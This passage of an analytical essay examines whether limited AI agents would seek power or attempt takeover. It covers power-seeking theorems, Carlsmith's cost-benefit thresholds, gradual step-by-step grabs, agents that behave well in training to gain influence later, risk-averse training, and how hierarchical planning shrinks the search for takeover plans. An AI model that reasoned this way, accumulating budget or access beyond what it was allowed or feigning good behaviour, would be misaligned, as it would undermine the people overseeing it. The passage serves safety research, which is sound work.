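Edelman thought companies would take the first problem seriously because tampering would hurt their own business. He replied to the second problem that occasional deception wasn't enough to make the essay's second hypothesis true, because that would require nearly every powerful AI to be deceptive. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less dangerous, but thought developers might still be unable to tell deceptive models from honest ones.

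### What AI forecasting results can test

If foresight has a ceiling, it should show up in forecasting competitions, where people and AI systems predict the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

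The bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would mean equal performance, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. The further rise to −0.26 in the summer was too small to be significant. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

Other results put AI close to the best human forecasters. The July 2026 leaderboard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close, and a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup.

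In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed that AI had caught up. In its work for clients, it had not found language models to be as good as superforecasters, though its sample was small. It also objected that Metaculus questions are short-term by definition. A typical question from early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

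A tie on such questions has two possible explanations. Both teams might be close to the limit of what anyone can predict a few months ahead, so more ability would barely help. Or the bots might have reached the human level and will later surpass it. A tie in one contest doesn't show which explanation is right, or prove that the two teams are equally good.

A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. So skill still matters at this range, although the best forecasters might still have been near the limit of what could be predicted.

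None of this shows whether forecasts of five or ten years have reached a limit. In the model with doubling errors, two forecasters can be equally good at three months because they have the same data and skill, even though a much better forecaster would still beat both at nine months. They can also be equally good at twelve months because nobody can beat the rule of thumb. A better test would give forecasters of very different ability the same questions at several horizons. If the gap between them disappeared at five years, and didn't reopen as AI models improved, that would support Barak and Edelman's argument. The test would take years to score, and it would still measure prediction rather than an agent's ability to influence events.

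### Unpredictability and the value of resources

People who want to prevent a takeover face an unpredictable world too. They can't know years in advance which system an AI might attack or which officials it might try to influence. Barak and Edelman recommend defences that don't depend on such forecasts, such as making computer systems secure against any intruder. With help from short-term AIs, people might be able to prove mathematically that much more software is secure.

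Kosoy replied that writing down exactly what a large system should do would take enormous effort, and that a proof about software can miss a flaw in the hardware. Barak expected attackers and defenders to keep finding and fixing weaknesses, as they do now, with AI helping both. Christiano worried that the AIs guarding against a takeover might join it if they were also misaligned. None of these disagreements depends on who can predict further ahead.

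Unpredictability also changes which preparations are worth making. Suppose one of ten equally likely situations will arise next year. An agent can prepare a detailed script that works in only one of them, or save money and computing power that would be enough in six of them. If it can predict the situation with 90% accuracy, the script is better, because it works 90% of the time and the resources work 60% of the time. If it can't predict the situation at all, the resources are better, because the script's success rate falls to 10%.

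An agent with poor foresight therefore has less reason to follow a takeover plan but may have more reason to gather resources that are useful in many situations. This is also power-seeking, and an agent can decide to do it without forecasting far ahead.

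## The argument that small gains in power need no long plan

An agent can gather useful resources without knowing what it will eventually do with them. At each choice, it can prefer the option that leaves it with more money, access or allies, because these help with its current task. People who give this reply to the argument from depth can accept that takeover plans are too hard to find, but they deny that an agent needs one to become more powerful.

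Suppose an AI agent orders supplies for a company. Waiting for approval delays its orders, so it asks for permission to spend up to $500 on its own. Staff are slow to answer its questions about stock, so it asks for access to the database. It helps the warehouse manager with a report, and the manager starts to handle its deliveries first. Each step helps the agent within days and would be worth taking even if it never took the others. After a year the agent has a budget, access to data and an ally, though it never planned to get all three.

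This takes very little computation, because at each choice the agent only has to compare its options by looking one step ahead. That method works for the supply agent because each gain is useful by itself. It would work poorly for a takeover, where most steps achieve little until later ones succeed.

One convenient example doesn't show that this is common. The argument also needs a reason to think options that give an agent more power usually help with its task, whatever the task is.

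### Influence-seeking in trained systems

Paul Christiano gave an early informal version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train a model by searching through many possible patterns of behaviour and keeping those that score well. Some patterns might be influence-seeking, meaning they tend to expand their own influence, and these would score well too because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't use the score to distinguish a system that pursues the goal they intended from one that does the same work to gain influence.

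Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to make themselves useful and look harmless at first. They might earn money for themselves and their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. If people gave more influence to systems that seemed well behaved, seeming well behaved would become the best way to gain influence. Society might eventually depend so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many failed together. The systems could then gain more by no longer cooperating. No system has to plan that moment years ahead, and a war or natural disaster might bring it about.

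Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. On the other hand, training changes a model gradually, so the model might already be doing roughly what its developers want before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

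His account combines two processes that need different amounts of foresight. Patterns that expand their influence can come to dominate a large system just because they expand, as fast-growing companies can dominate an economy. This needs no planning. But a model that does good work during training so that it can gain influence afterwards has to understand that it is being trained and consider what happens after training ends. Its plan may be short, but the model needs more foresight than the supply agent does.

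### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Christiano's claim that many different goals lead to influence-seeking is partly about how many goals do so. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes a similar idea using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time.

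They define power as the average best value that an agent could attain over many possible goals:

```
POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]
```

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function drawn at random. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if R were its goal. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away counts γ^n times as much as an immediate one. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the random draws of R. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

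For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can move to any of n end states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n such numbers. A second end state raises its power from 0.50 to 0.67, but an eleventh raises it only from 0.909 to 0.917.

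Turner and colleagues proved that keeping more options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world, which the agent can reach only through those actions. Suppose the first action also leaves the agent with a copy of every option it would have after the second, and perhaps some others, where a copy is an option that matches the original once the states are relabeled. If we then take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second.

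A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

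However, more power is not always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals and is a detour for the rest. Similarly, a distant airport with flights to three cities offers more choice than a nearby one with flights to two of them, but most passengers may do better to use the nearby one.

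These theorems are about optimal policies, which take every future consequence into account. A bounded agent can't do that, so the theorems don't yet answer the argument from depth.

### One end state on the left and three on the right

A smaller example shows what happens when the agent can't assess everything. The agent can go left to one end state, or right to any of three. The four rewards are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that can compare all four goes right with probability 3/4.

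Now suppose the agent can assess the state on the left but only k of the three on the right, and picks the best one it has assessed. It is choosing among k + 1 states, so it goes right with probability k/(k + 1). That is 3/4 if it can assess all three and 2/3 if it can assess two. If it can assess only one, the probability is 1/2 and the tendency to go right disappears, because the other two states don't affect its choice.

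The agent can also wait until it reaches the states on the right to assess them. Suppose the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent knows what the left is worth and that it can compare all three states on the right once it gets there. The best of the three is worth 3/4 on average, so the agent goes right whenever the left is worth less than that, which happens three times in four. If it can assess only k of them on arrival, it again goes right with probability k/(k + 1).

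This second agent doesn't search before it chooses. It uses an estimate, which it could have learned from earlier tasks, of how valuable it is to be in a position with several usable options. An agent can therefore tend towards power without a plan for using it, if it can usually make good use of the extra options later.

Turner and colleagues discuss this limit in an appendix on power for suboptimal agents. They point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent can again go left or right, but the number of actions it has is a one followed by ten billion zeros. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth.

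By the original definition, the right offers more power because it has three end states and the left has two. But an agent that learns by trying random actions will soon find both states on the left and almost certainly only one on the right, so the left offers this agent more power. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy in their definition with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

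The agent's tendency can therefore reverse as it learns. It goes left with probability 2/3 when it knows three end states, but right with probability 3/5 once it knows all five. Routes to decisive power may be like the two hidden actions, which have no effect on an agent that doesn't know about them. Money and computing power are different because many agents already know how to use them.

### Agents that do not optimise

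Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices, not on whether the agent behaves optimally. These settings might be the goal it pursues or the reward function that developers use to train it.

The simplest example is a Pac-Man who can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If death is worth 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he chooses death. If death swaps values with either fruit, he chooses that fruit. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead him to choose death and four lead him to choose a fruit. He has to stay alive to reach either fruit, so most assignments lead him to keep his options open.

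Turner and Tadepalli generalised this count. Suppose each setting that leads the agent to a set of outcomes A can be matched with n settings that lead it to another set B, and no setting is matched twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The result doesn't depend on how the agent decides. It covers an agent that picks one of Pac-Man's outcomes at random, and one that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only on a 1. It doesn't cover an agent that always chooses death, because no setting changes its choice.

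The argument also covers an agent that plans only one step ahead. At the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can move down or take one of four other actions. Turner and Tadepalli considered an agent that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. At least four times as many reward functions make it choose one of the other four actions as make it move down.

But this agent isn't seeking power in any useful sense. It usually avoids going down because there are more alternatives now, whether or not they leave it with more options later. In the earlier work by Turner and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the reward in the next state. If two states' rewards come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either one, however many options each opens up. A completely short-sighted agent with no value estimate to make up for it gains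 power only by accident or when the power brings immediate reward.

The supply agent benefits from its gains almost at once, so it needs very little foresight. It would need more foresight to save money for an unknown future task, unless it had learned that savings usually help.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply their result to training. Developers can retarget a useful training method to many tasks by changing the reward, so the two researchers speculate that more useful methods will be more retargetable and produce stronger tendencies to seek power. The result depends only on how the trained agent's behaviour changes when developers change the reward, so it applies even if the agent doesn't treat the reward as its goal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

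### When options cannot be ranked by power

In the left-right example, it is easy to see which side offers more power, but Tarsney argues that real options often can't be ranked this way. He treats a position as the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from it, where each lottery assigns probabilities to the outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more in every direction, any agent with goals will prefer it and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. He suggests that extra money, energy or computing power may come close to this. But most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and then the ranking can depend on the agent's goals.

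In his proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first kind lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
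| Easy to please (nine of the ten outcomes are good) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one of the ten outcomes is good) | 11% | 25% |

The first agent should choose the power to rule something out, while the second should choose the power to boost something. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will tend to choose if nothing is known about their goals.

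The difficulty nearly disappears when an agent could gain near-absolute power, which is why he thinks predictions are most reliable in that case. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome gives up almost nothing that another position would have offered. This limits the argument from small gains, because a slightly larger budget is far from absolute power. The argument therefore works best for gains that involve few trade-offs, such as the use of a spare machine. It is much less useful for predicting whether an agent would accept a promotion that made it less independent.

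### Possible goals and actual agents

Thorstad objects that counting possible goals tells us little about what an actual agent will do. He imagines choosing between helping an elderly woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, more of the possible swaps would lead to a crime, but he wouldn't be much more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, if an AI has learned reasonable values from its training, those values aren't picked at random from every possible arrangement of rewards.

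He also shows that the count depends on how someone describes the options. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent seems more likely to value all these states about equally and treat them much like a single shutdown state, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

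The left-right example has the same weakness, because the figure of 3/4 depends on the three states on the right having independent rewards. If those states always had the same reward as one another, they would count as a single state, and the agent would go right only half the time.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that the paper's results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The counts show what to expect from an agent whose goals are unknown, but people usually know something about the goals of an agent they have trained.

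Thorstad's objection is weaker against the informal argument, which doesn't depend on counting goals. The supply agent's task is known, and a larger budget helps with it. More money, access or computing power would help with many ordinary jobs, and people can check this task by task. His objection still matters for how an agent gets these things. An agent that values honesty and other people's property may ask for a machine but refuse to take one without permission. Thorstad also stresses that an agent that wants a larger budget may have no interest in power over humanity.

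### The cost of an extra option

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki write that adding new options can't lower the best result an agent could achieve if its existing options keep their value and stay available on terms no worse than before. But the new options may not improve that result either, and a trained agent may not use them well. Acquiring something in the real world also takes time, changes the situation and may provoke a response from other people.

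Even a moderate penalty can cancel the tendency. For example, the agent that compares the three states on the right only after it arrives might face a penalty of 0.25 for going right. Going right would then be worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so the agent would do so only half the time. An agent that already has ten such options gains less than 0.01 from an eleventh, so a much smaller penalty would deter it.

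These downsides are often easy to estimate for small gains. In the earlier decision tree, asking for a second machine takes half an hour and saves an average of 40% of the job's original length, so asking is worthwhile for any job longer than 75 minutes. The agent can work this out with a single comparison. If it took the machine without asking, it would save the half hour but would have to consider what might happen if someone noticed.

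## The argument that a limited agent would decline a risky power grab

An agent that takes a spare machine without permission may have to give it back, but one that tries to seize decisive power and fails may lose everything, because people would probably shut it down. An agent could therefore have good reason to turn down a takeover plan that might work, and even not to look for one.

### What a takeover has to beat

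Whether a takeover is worth attempting depends on what else the agent could do. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith compares the agent's favourite takeover plan with its best alternative. Five factors decide which one it should choose:

- satisfaction: how much the agent values the best alternative
- ambition: how much it values the position it would be in after a successful takeover
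- inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or stealing
- chance of success: how likely it thinks the takeover is to work
- aversion to failure: how much it dislikes trying and failing

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith applies these factors to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She believes she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeded, she would have to abandon her normal life, move to another country and take a new identity, so her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms. Her inhibition is partly her reluctance to lie and steal. She would lose little if the hack failed and nobody noticed, but she could lose a great deal if she were caught. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary.

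Suppose that success is worth 1 to her, failure 0 and her present job 0.6. An even chance of success is then worth 0.5, so she should keep her job even if she has no scruples about stealing. More generally, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

```
p > (S − F) / (A − I − F)
```

where S is satisfaction, A is ambition, I is inhibition and F is the value of failure. With the numbers above, she needs better than 60% odds. If lying and stealing would take 0.2 off the value of success, she needs 75%. If failure is worth −1 because it means prison, she needs 80%, or 89% with the inhibition as well.

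An AI agent that values its honest option at 0.6, full control at 1 and failure at 0 should refuse any takeover plan with a 60% or lower chance of success.

The agent also needs enough time to take power and then use it. Carlsmith thinks some commercial tasks require fairly long horizons, such as helping a company grow over five years, but sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about outcomes no matter how far in the future they occur. Developers might still create such an AI by accident, for example if it learned to prevent harm at any future date.

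A model by Saklakov shows how much patience matters. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) describes the model, in which people may shut the agent down at any step and the agent can accept a one-off loss from conflict to remove that risk. Suppose an agent earns one unit a day and has a 1% chance of being shut down after each day. If it values earnings 1% less for each day of delay, its future is worth about 50 units with the shutdown risk and 100 without it, so it would give up to 50 days' earnings to remove the risk. If it values earnings 10% less for each day of delay, the two futures are worth 9.2 and 10 units, and it wouldn't give up even one day's earnings.

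### Why the classic argument needs an easy takeover

In the classic argument for AI takeover, success is so easy that the AI hardly has to consider how bad failure would be, and there are so many routes that it can probably find one that doesn't require anything it is averse to doing. The formula then reduces to comparing ambition with satisfaction, and the slightest preference for full control is enough to make the AI seek it.

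Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip depends on the takeover carrying almost no risk. Carlsmith points out that the plan looks much less appealing if it has even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. If the AI was already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, trying to take over would make it less likely to achieve its goal.

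Whether an AI would try to seize power depends on what routes it has as well as on its odds of success. An AI with a strong aversion to killing might refuse a route that required it, even if that route was nearly certain to work. Defenders of the classic argument reply that a capable AI would get around such an aversion, perhaps by finding a way to cause deaths that didn't count as killing by its own definition. Getting around aversions is harder for an agent that can succeed only by a few specific methods, such as hacking data centres or lying to people. Carlsmith suggests that even fairly imprecise training against those methods might be enough to deter such an agent.

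An agent may also want other things that a takeover would interfere with. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. A month-long campaign of hacking and construction would make them slightly surer of getting the paperclip, but they would miss the week with their family. The available kind of takeover may also be unappealing. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it.

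The argument for restraint applies to agents that face a serious risk of failure, so it is little comfort if an AI could take over easily. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would be able to do so if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast.

### The cost of looking for a plan

The argument so far assumes that the agent already has a plan. A bounded agent has to find one, which takes time and computation it could use for something else. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's essay, makes a similar point about himself. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it.

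Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) laid the groundwork for treating thinking as something an agent chooses to do when the benefits justify the resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation: the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then continues thinking in the best way, minus a penalty for the resources all that thinking uses. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

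Suppose the agent's honest option is worth 0.6, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a takeover plan that is certain to work. That plan would be worth 0.4 more than the honest option, so the agent should give up at most 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004 to search for it. If the plan would work only 80% of the time, the gain is 0.2 and the limit falls to 0.00002. If the best plan it could find would work 60% of the time or less, the search is worth nothing, because the plan would be no better than the honest option.

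Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use the same reasoning to explain how people think. They look for the mental strategy with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and attention it uses, including what those resources could have contributed to other decisions. Satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, can be rational by this standard. A person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles may take the second without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs are above $5.

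An agent that satisfices, taking the first option it finds that is good enough, might accept its honest option and never compare it with a takeover. But satisficing doesn't favour honest options. If the first good enough option the agent found was to use someone else's computers without permission, it would take that.

Calculating exactly how much to think is also too hard. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that some researchers therefore use "myopic" methods, which consider only the immediate benefit of the next computation. Such a method would probably undervalue the search for a takeover plan. A single hour of planning might not improve the decision, so the agent would stop at once, even if a hundred hours would have produced an excellent plan.

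Developers have started to apply these ideas to AI systems. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to the reasoning of language models. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It covers reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results, all of which slow the agent down. Agents that weigh their thinking this way would have less reason to consider plans unrelated to their task, at least while thinking took significant time or computation.

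### One leap or twenty steps

A limited agent may have better choices than trying to take full control in one step. Suppose it can instead take control in twenty steps, which raise the value of its position from 0.6 to 1 in increments of 0.02. Each step also has a small chance of leaving it with nothing.

If each step carries a 1% chance of ruin, the agent completes all twenty steps 82% of the time (0.99^20). The series is then worth 0.82, well above the value of the honest option. If the chance is 5%, the agent completes them only 36% of the time, and it should stay honest. An agent that refuses to seize power in a single move with even odds can therefore still accept twenty steps to the same outcome if the risk at each step is low enough.

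Dividing the takeover into steps doesn't reduce the risk by itself. A single attempt with an 82% chance of success would be just as attractive. The steps are better only if their total risk is lower, perhaps because people pay less attention to small changes. But steps also let the agent stop partway and keep what it has gained.

A step is worth taking if (1 − r)(v + 0.02) is greater than v, where v is the value of the agent's current position and r is the chance of ruin. A successful step always adds 0.02, but the agent has more to lose after each one.

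| Chance of ruin at each step | Chance of completing all twenty steps | Steps worth taking if the agent can stop at any point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | All twenty |
| 3% | 54% | Three |
| 5% | 36% | None |

At 3%, the agent takes three steps and stops at 0.66, because a fourth would risk too much for the same gain. So an agent can seek some power and then stop seeking more without any change in its goals.

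The cost of thinking also favours the steps, since none of them needs a search for a complete plan.

Assuming that one failure ruins the agent is harsh when the gains are small. An employee who asks for a larger budget and is refused usually still has a job. If the agent lost only the new gain when a step failed, each step would still be worth 0.019 on average with a 5% chance of failure, and the agent should take all twenty. The example also keeps the risk the same at every step, although people may respond more strongly as the agent's power grows.

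### Trade instead of conflict

The honest option's value of 0.6 is an assumption. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argued that honest options could be valuable even to AIs that don't share human values. An AI that wanted paperclips could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services and use the money to buy an enormous number of paperclips. A violent takeover would risk all of that, and other people and AIs would fight back.

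Barnett also thought wars were unlikely to set all AIs against all humans. AIs with different goals would have little reason to form one coalition, so each side in a conflict might include both AIs and humans. An AI that planned a takeover would have to worry about AIs that weren't loyal to humans but had their own reasons to stop it.

He argues on economic grounds that war wastes resources that both sides could share. Suppose an AI and its human opponents each had an even chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of all resources. Each side could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 0.4, such as an equal split.

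The terms of a compromise get much worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 0.76 from fighting and people only 0.04. A deal that gave the AI 95% of everything and people 5% would then be better for both sides than war, even though it would leave people with almost nothing.

Some people argue that powerful agents with different values would try to take power from one another. Barnett replied that this argument "proves too much", because most other people don't share all his values, yet they haven't violently disempowered him. But people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, which may not be true of future AIs.

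Another commenter said that Barnett was really denying the classic premise that takeover would be very easy. Barnett disagreed, arguing that the benefits of takeover relative to compromise can shrink as takeover becomes easier, so an AI that could easily take over might still do slightly better by compromising. This seems possible, but only if the compromise gave the AI nearly everything it could get by force.

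The same commenter pointed out that AIs might not need violence. They might spread an ideology that led people to serve them, or find a legal way to build factories whose heat eventually boiled the oceans. Barnett conceded that his argument didn't cover people voluntarily handing over control through a peaceful and lawful process.

Potapov suggests another alternative to conflict, in which an AI cooperates with people while it builds its own industry in space and gradually comes to depend on them less. Early on, a conflict would cut it off from the factories and energy it needed, so a patient AI would have reason to cooperate. But the AI would still end up beyond human control, so this is a reason to expect less conflict early on, not less power-seeking.

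### Training AI systems to avoid risk

Developers could try to make risky power grabs less attractive to AIs. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have. An AI with this attitude would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would then pay it for honest work, so that it had something to lose.

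The proposal is meant for AIs that turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend. If such an AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, and thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Thornley and MacAskill recommend instead that an AI value wealth of w dollars at

```
u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)
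```

This value rises quickly at first but can never exceed 1. A guaranteed $394 is already worth 0.98, so the AI would give it up only for a better than 98% chance at the universe. Even if the AI thought people were only 51% likely to pay, it would prefer the offer of $394 to an even chance of taking over. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day. A much less cautious AI could still be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

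An AI that followed the original formula would also turn down most gradual takeovers. Once it had $500, it wouldn't accept a 1% risk of losing everything, no matter how much money it could gain, whereas the agent in the twenty-step example accepts that risk twenty times.

However, if developers train an AI too strongly against large gambles, small, safe grabs such as petty theft could become more attractive to it. Suppose an AI can work honestly for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. An AI that follows the formula works honestly, but one that is ten times as risk-averse steals the money.

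Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method fails if an AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of getting paid. They hope that less powerful AIs would help people make the most powerful ones safe. On LessWrong, one reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* argued that developers would be a continuing danger to the AI, since they might take away its wealth by mistake or through a change of policy. Over many years, that danger might exceed the one-time risk of an escape. Thornley replied that the AI would care about little beyond its next $400, which it would earn in 40 days at $10 a day, so distant dangers would hardly affect its choice. Another reader worried that people would take the evidence from a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than anything an AI revealed as part of a deal.

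Developers also have to train this caution using small gambles and hope that it carries over to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option in about 2% of cases before training and about 70% after the most effective kinds of training. That is a large increase, but caution that fails about 30% of the time is a poor safeguard against takeover.

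In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character instead. They wrote descriptions of a cautious agent and trained four models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. Tests on standard gambles showed that the two Gemma models learned this readily and the two Qwen models much less so. But when the researchers changed the format of the choices, the best versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice at least 90% of the time, far more often than models trained directly on gambles. One Gemma model became so cautious that it refused every gamble in a test that rewarded accepting good ones.

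All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. That might make long takeover plans less appealing, but it could also make quick gains more appealing. The tests measured the models' choices in questions about gambles, and an agent may act differently when it has a real opportunity to seize resources.

### When a limited agent might still try

Thinking costs much less for software than for people, and developers can run many copies of the same AI. The figures in *Risk-Averse AIs* imply a price of about $12 for a million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. If the difference between failure and full control were worth $1,000 to an agent, its search limit of 0.00004 of that value would be 4 cents, enough for about 3,300 tokens. If the difference were worth $1 billion, the limit would be $40,000, enough for more than three billion tokens.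 An agent that valued full control this highly could therefore justify a lot of thinking about an unlikely plan.

Even if thinking used no resources, the agent would still need a plan with better than 60% odds, although a longer search might find one. The search could also be dangerous if people read the agent's reasoning. A one-in-10,000 chance of being shut down for looking would give the agent an expected loss of 0.00006, more than its expected gain of 0.00004.

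An agent with little to lose is a more serious problem for the argument. If its honest option is worth 0.05 instead of 0.6, any leap with better than 5% odds is worthwhile. Twenty steps with a 5% chance of ruin at each would also be worth taking, because the agent would have a 36% chance of surviving them all and gaining full control. Thornley and MacAskill think that an AI with unintended goals would be in this position by default, since people would modify it or shut it down if it pursued those goals openly. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly guessed that the honest option would be worth close to zero to such an AI, because its values would hardly overlap with people's. Paying the AI could help, but only if it could buy something it wanted and trusted people to pay.

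An agent that declines to attempt a takeover today may also just be waiting for better odds. If it has a 50% chance of success now and expects a 70% chance next year, it can do honest work in the meantime, and its behaviour would look the same as that of an agent that never intended to try.

The argument assumes that the agent knows its odds reasonably well. Carlsmith makes this assumption explicitly, but limited agents often misjudge risks. Lieder and Griffiths describe how people who can consider only a few outcomes tend to focus on the best and worst ones. This can make them too cautious, as with fear of flying, or too willing to gamble, as with lotteries. An AI with limited attention might make either mistake.

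Considering more plans can make an agent's overconfidence worse. Suppose an agent considers 100 takeover plans, each with a true 40% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The plan that looks best will appear to have about a 65% chance, so the agent will take a gamble it should refuse.

Many agents can produce the same result even if each considers only one plan. If 1,000 agents made independent estimates with the same error distribution, about 23 would wrongly conclude that their odds were better than 60%. The other 977 agents' caution wouldn't stop those 23 from trying, though an early failure might put people on their guard.

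Experience may not correct the mistake either. An agent that has taken twenty steps without getting caught has some reason to think the risk is low, but more than a third of agents would get that far even if each step carried a 5% chance of ruin. The agents that were ruined could not learn from the experience.

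## Whether breaking a goal into subgoals makes deep plans findable

People usually plan a long project as a few large steps and work out the details of each later. Someone moving abroad, for example, might plan to find a job, get a visa and rent a flat before working out how to do any of them. Hierarchical planning programs work the same way, first choosing coarse steps or subgoals and then filling in the details of each. The argument from depth is based on the number of possible sequences of detailed steps, so it may greatly overstate how hard a takeover plan is to find.

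A plan with 12 steps and ten options at each step has 10^12 possible sequences. A hierarchical planner might first choose four coarse steps, with ten options for each, and then find three detailed steps to carry out each one. It needs at most 10^4 checks for the coarse plan and 4 × 10^3 for the details, or 14,000 in all. This is far fewer because the planner adds the checks for each part, whereas a flat search, which has no coarse steps, multiplies them.

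The search for the 30-step takeover from the earlier example shrinks even more. If the plan divides into six coarse steps of five detailed steps each, the planner needs 10^6 + 6 × 10^5 = 1.6 million checks instead of 10^30. A computer that makes a billion checks a second would finish in under two milliseconds.

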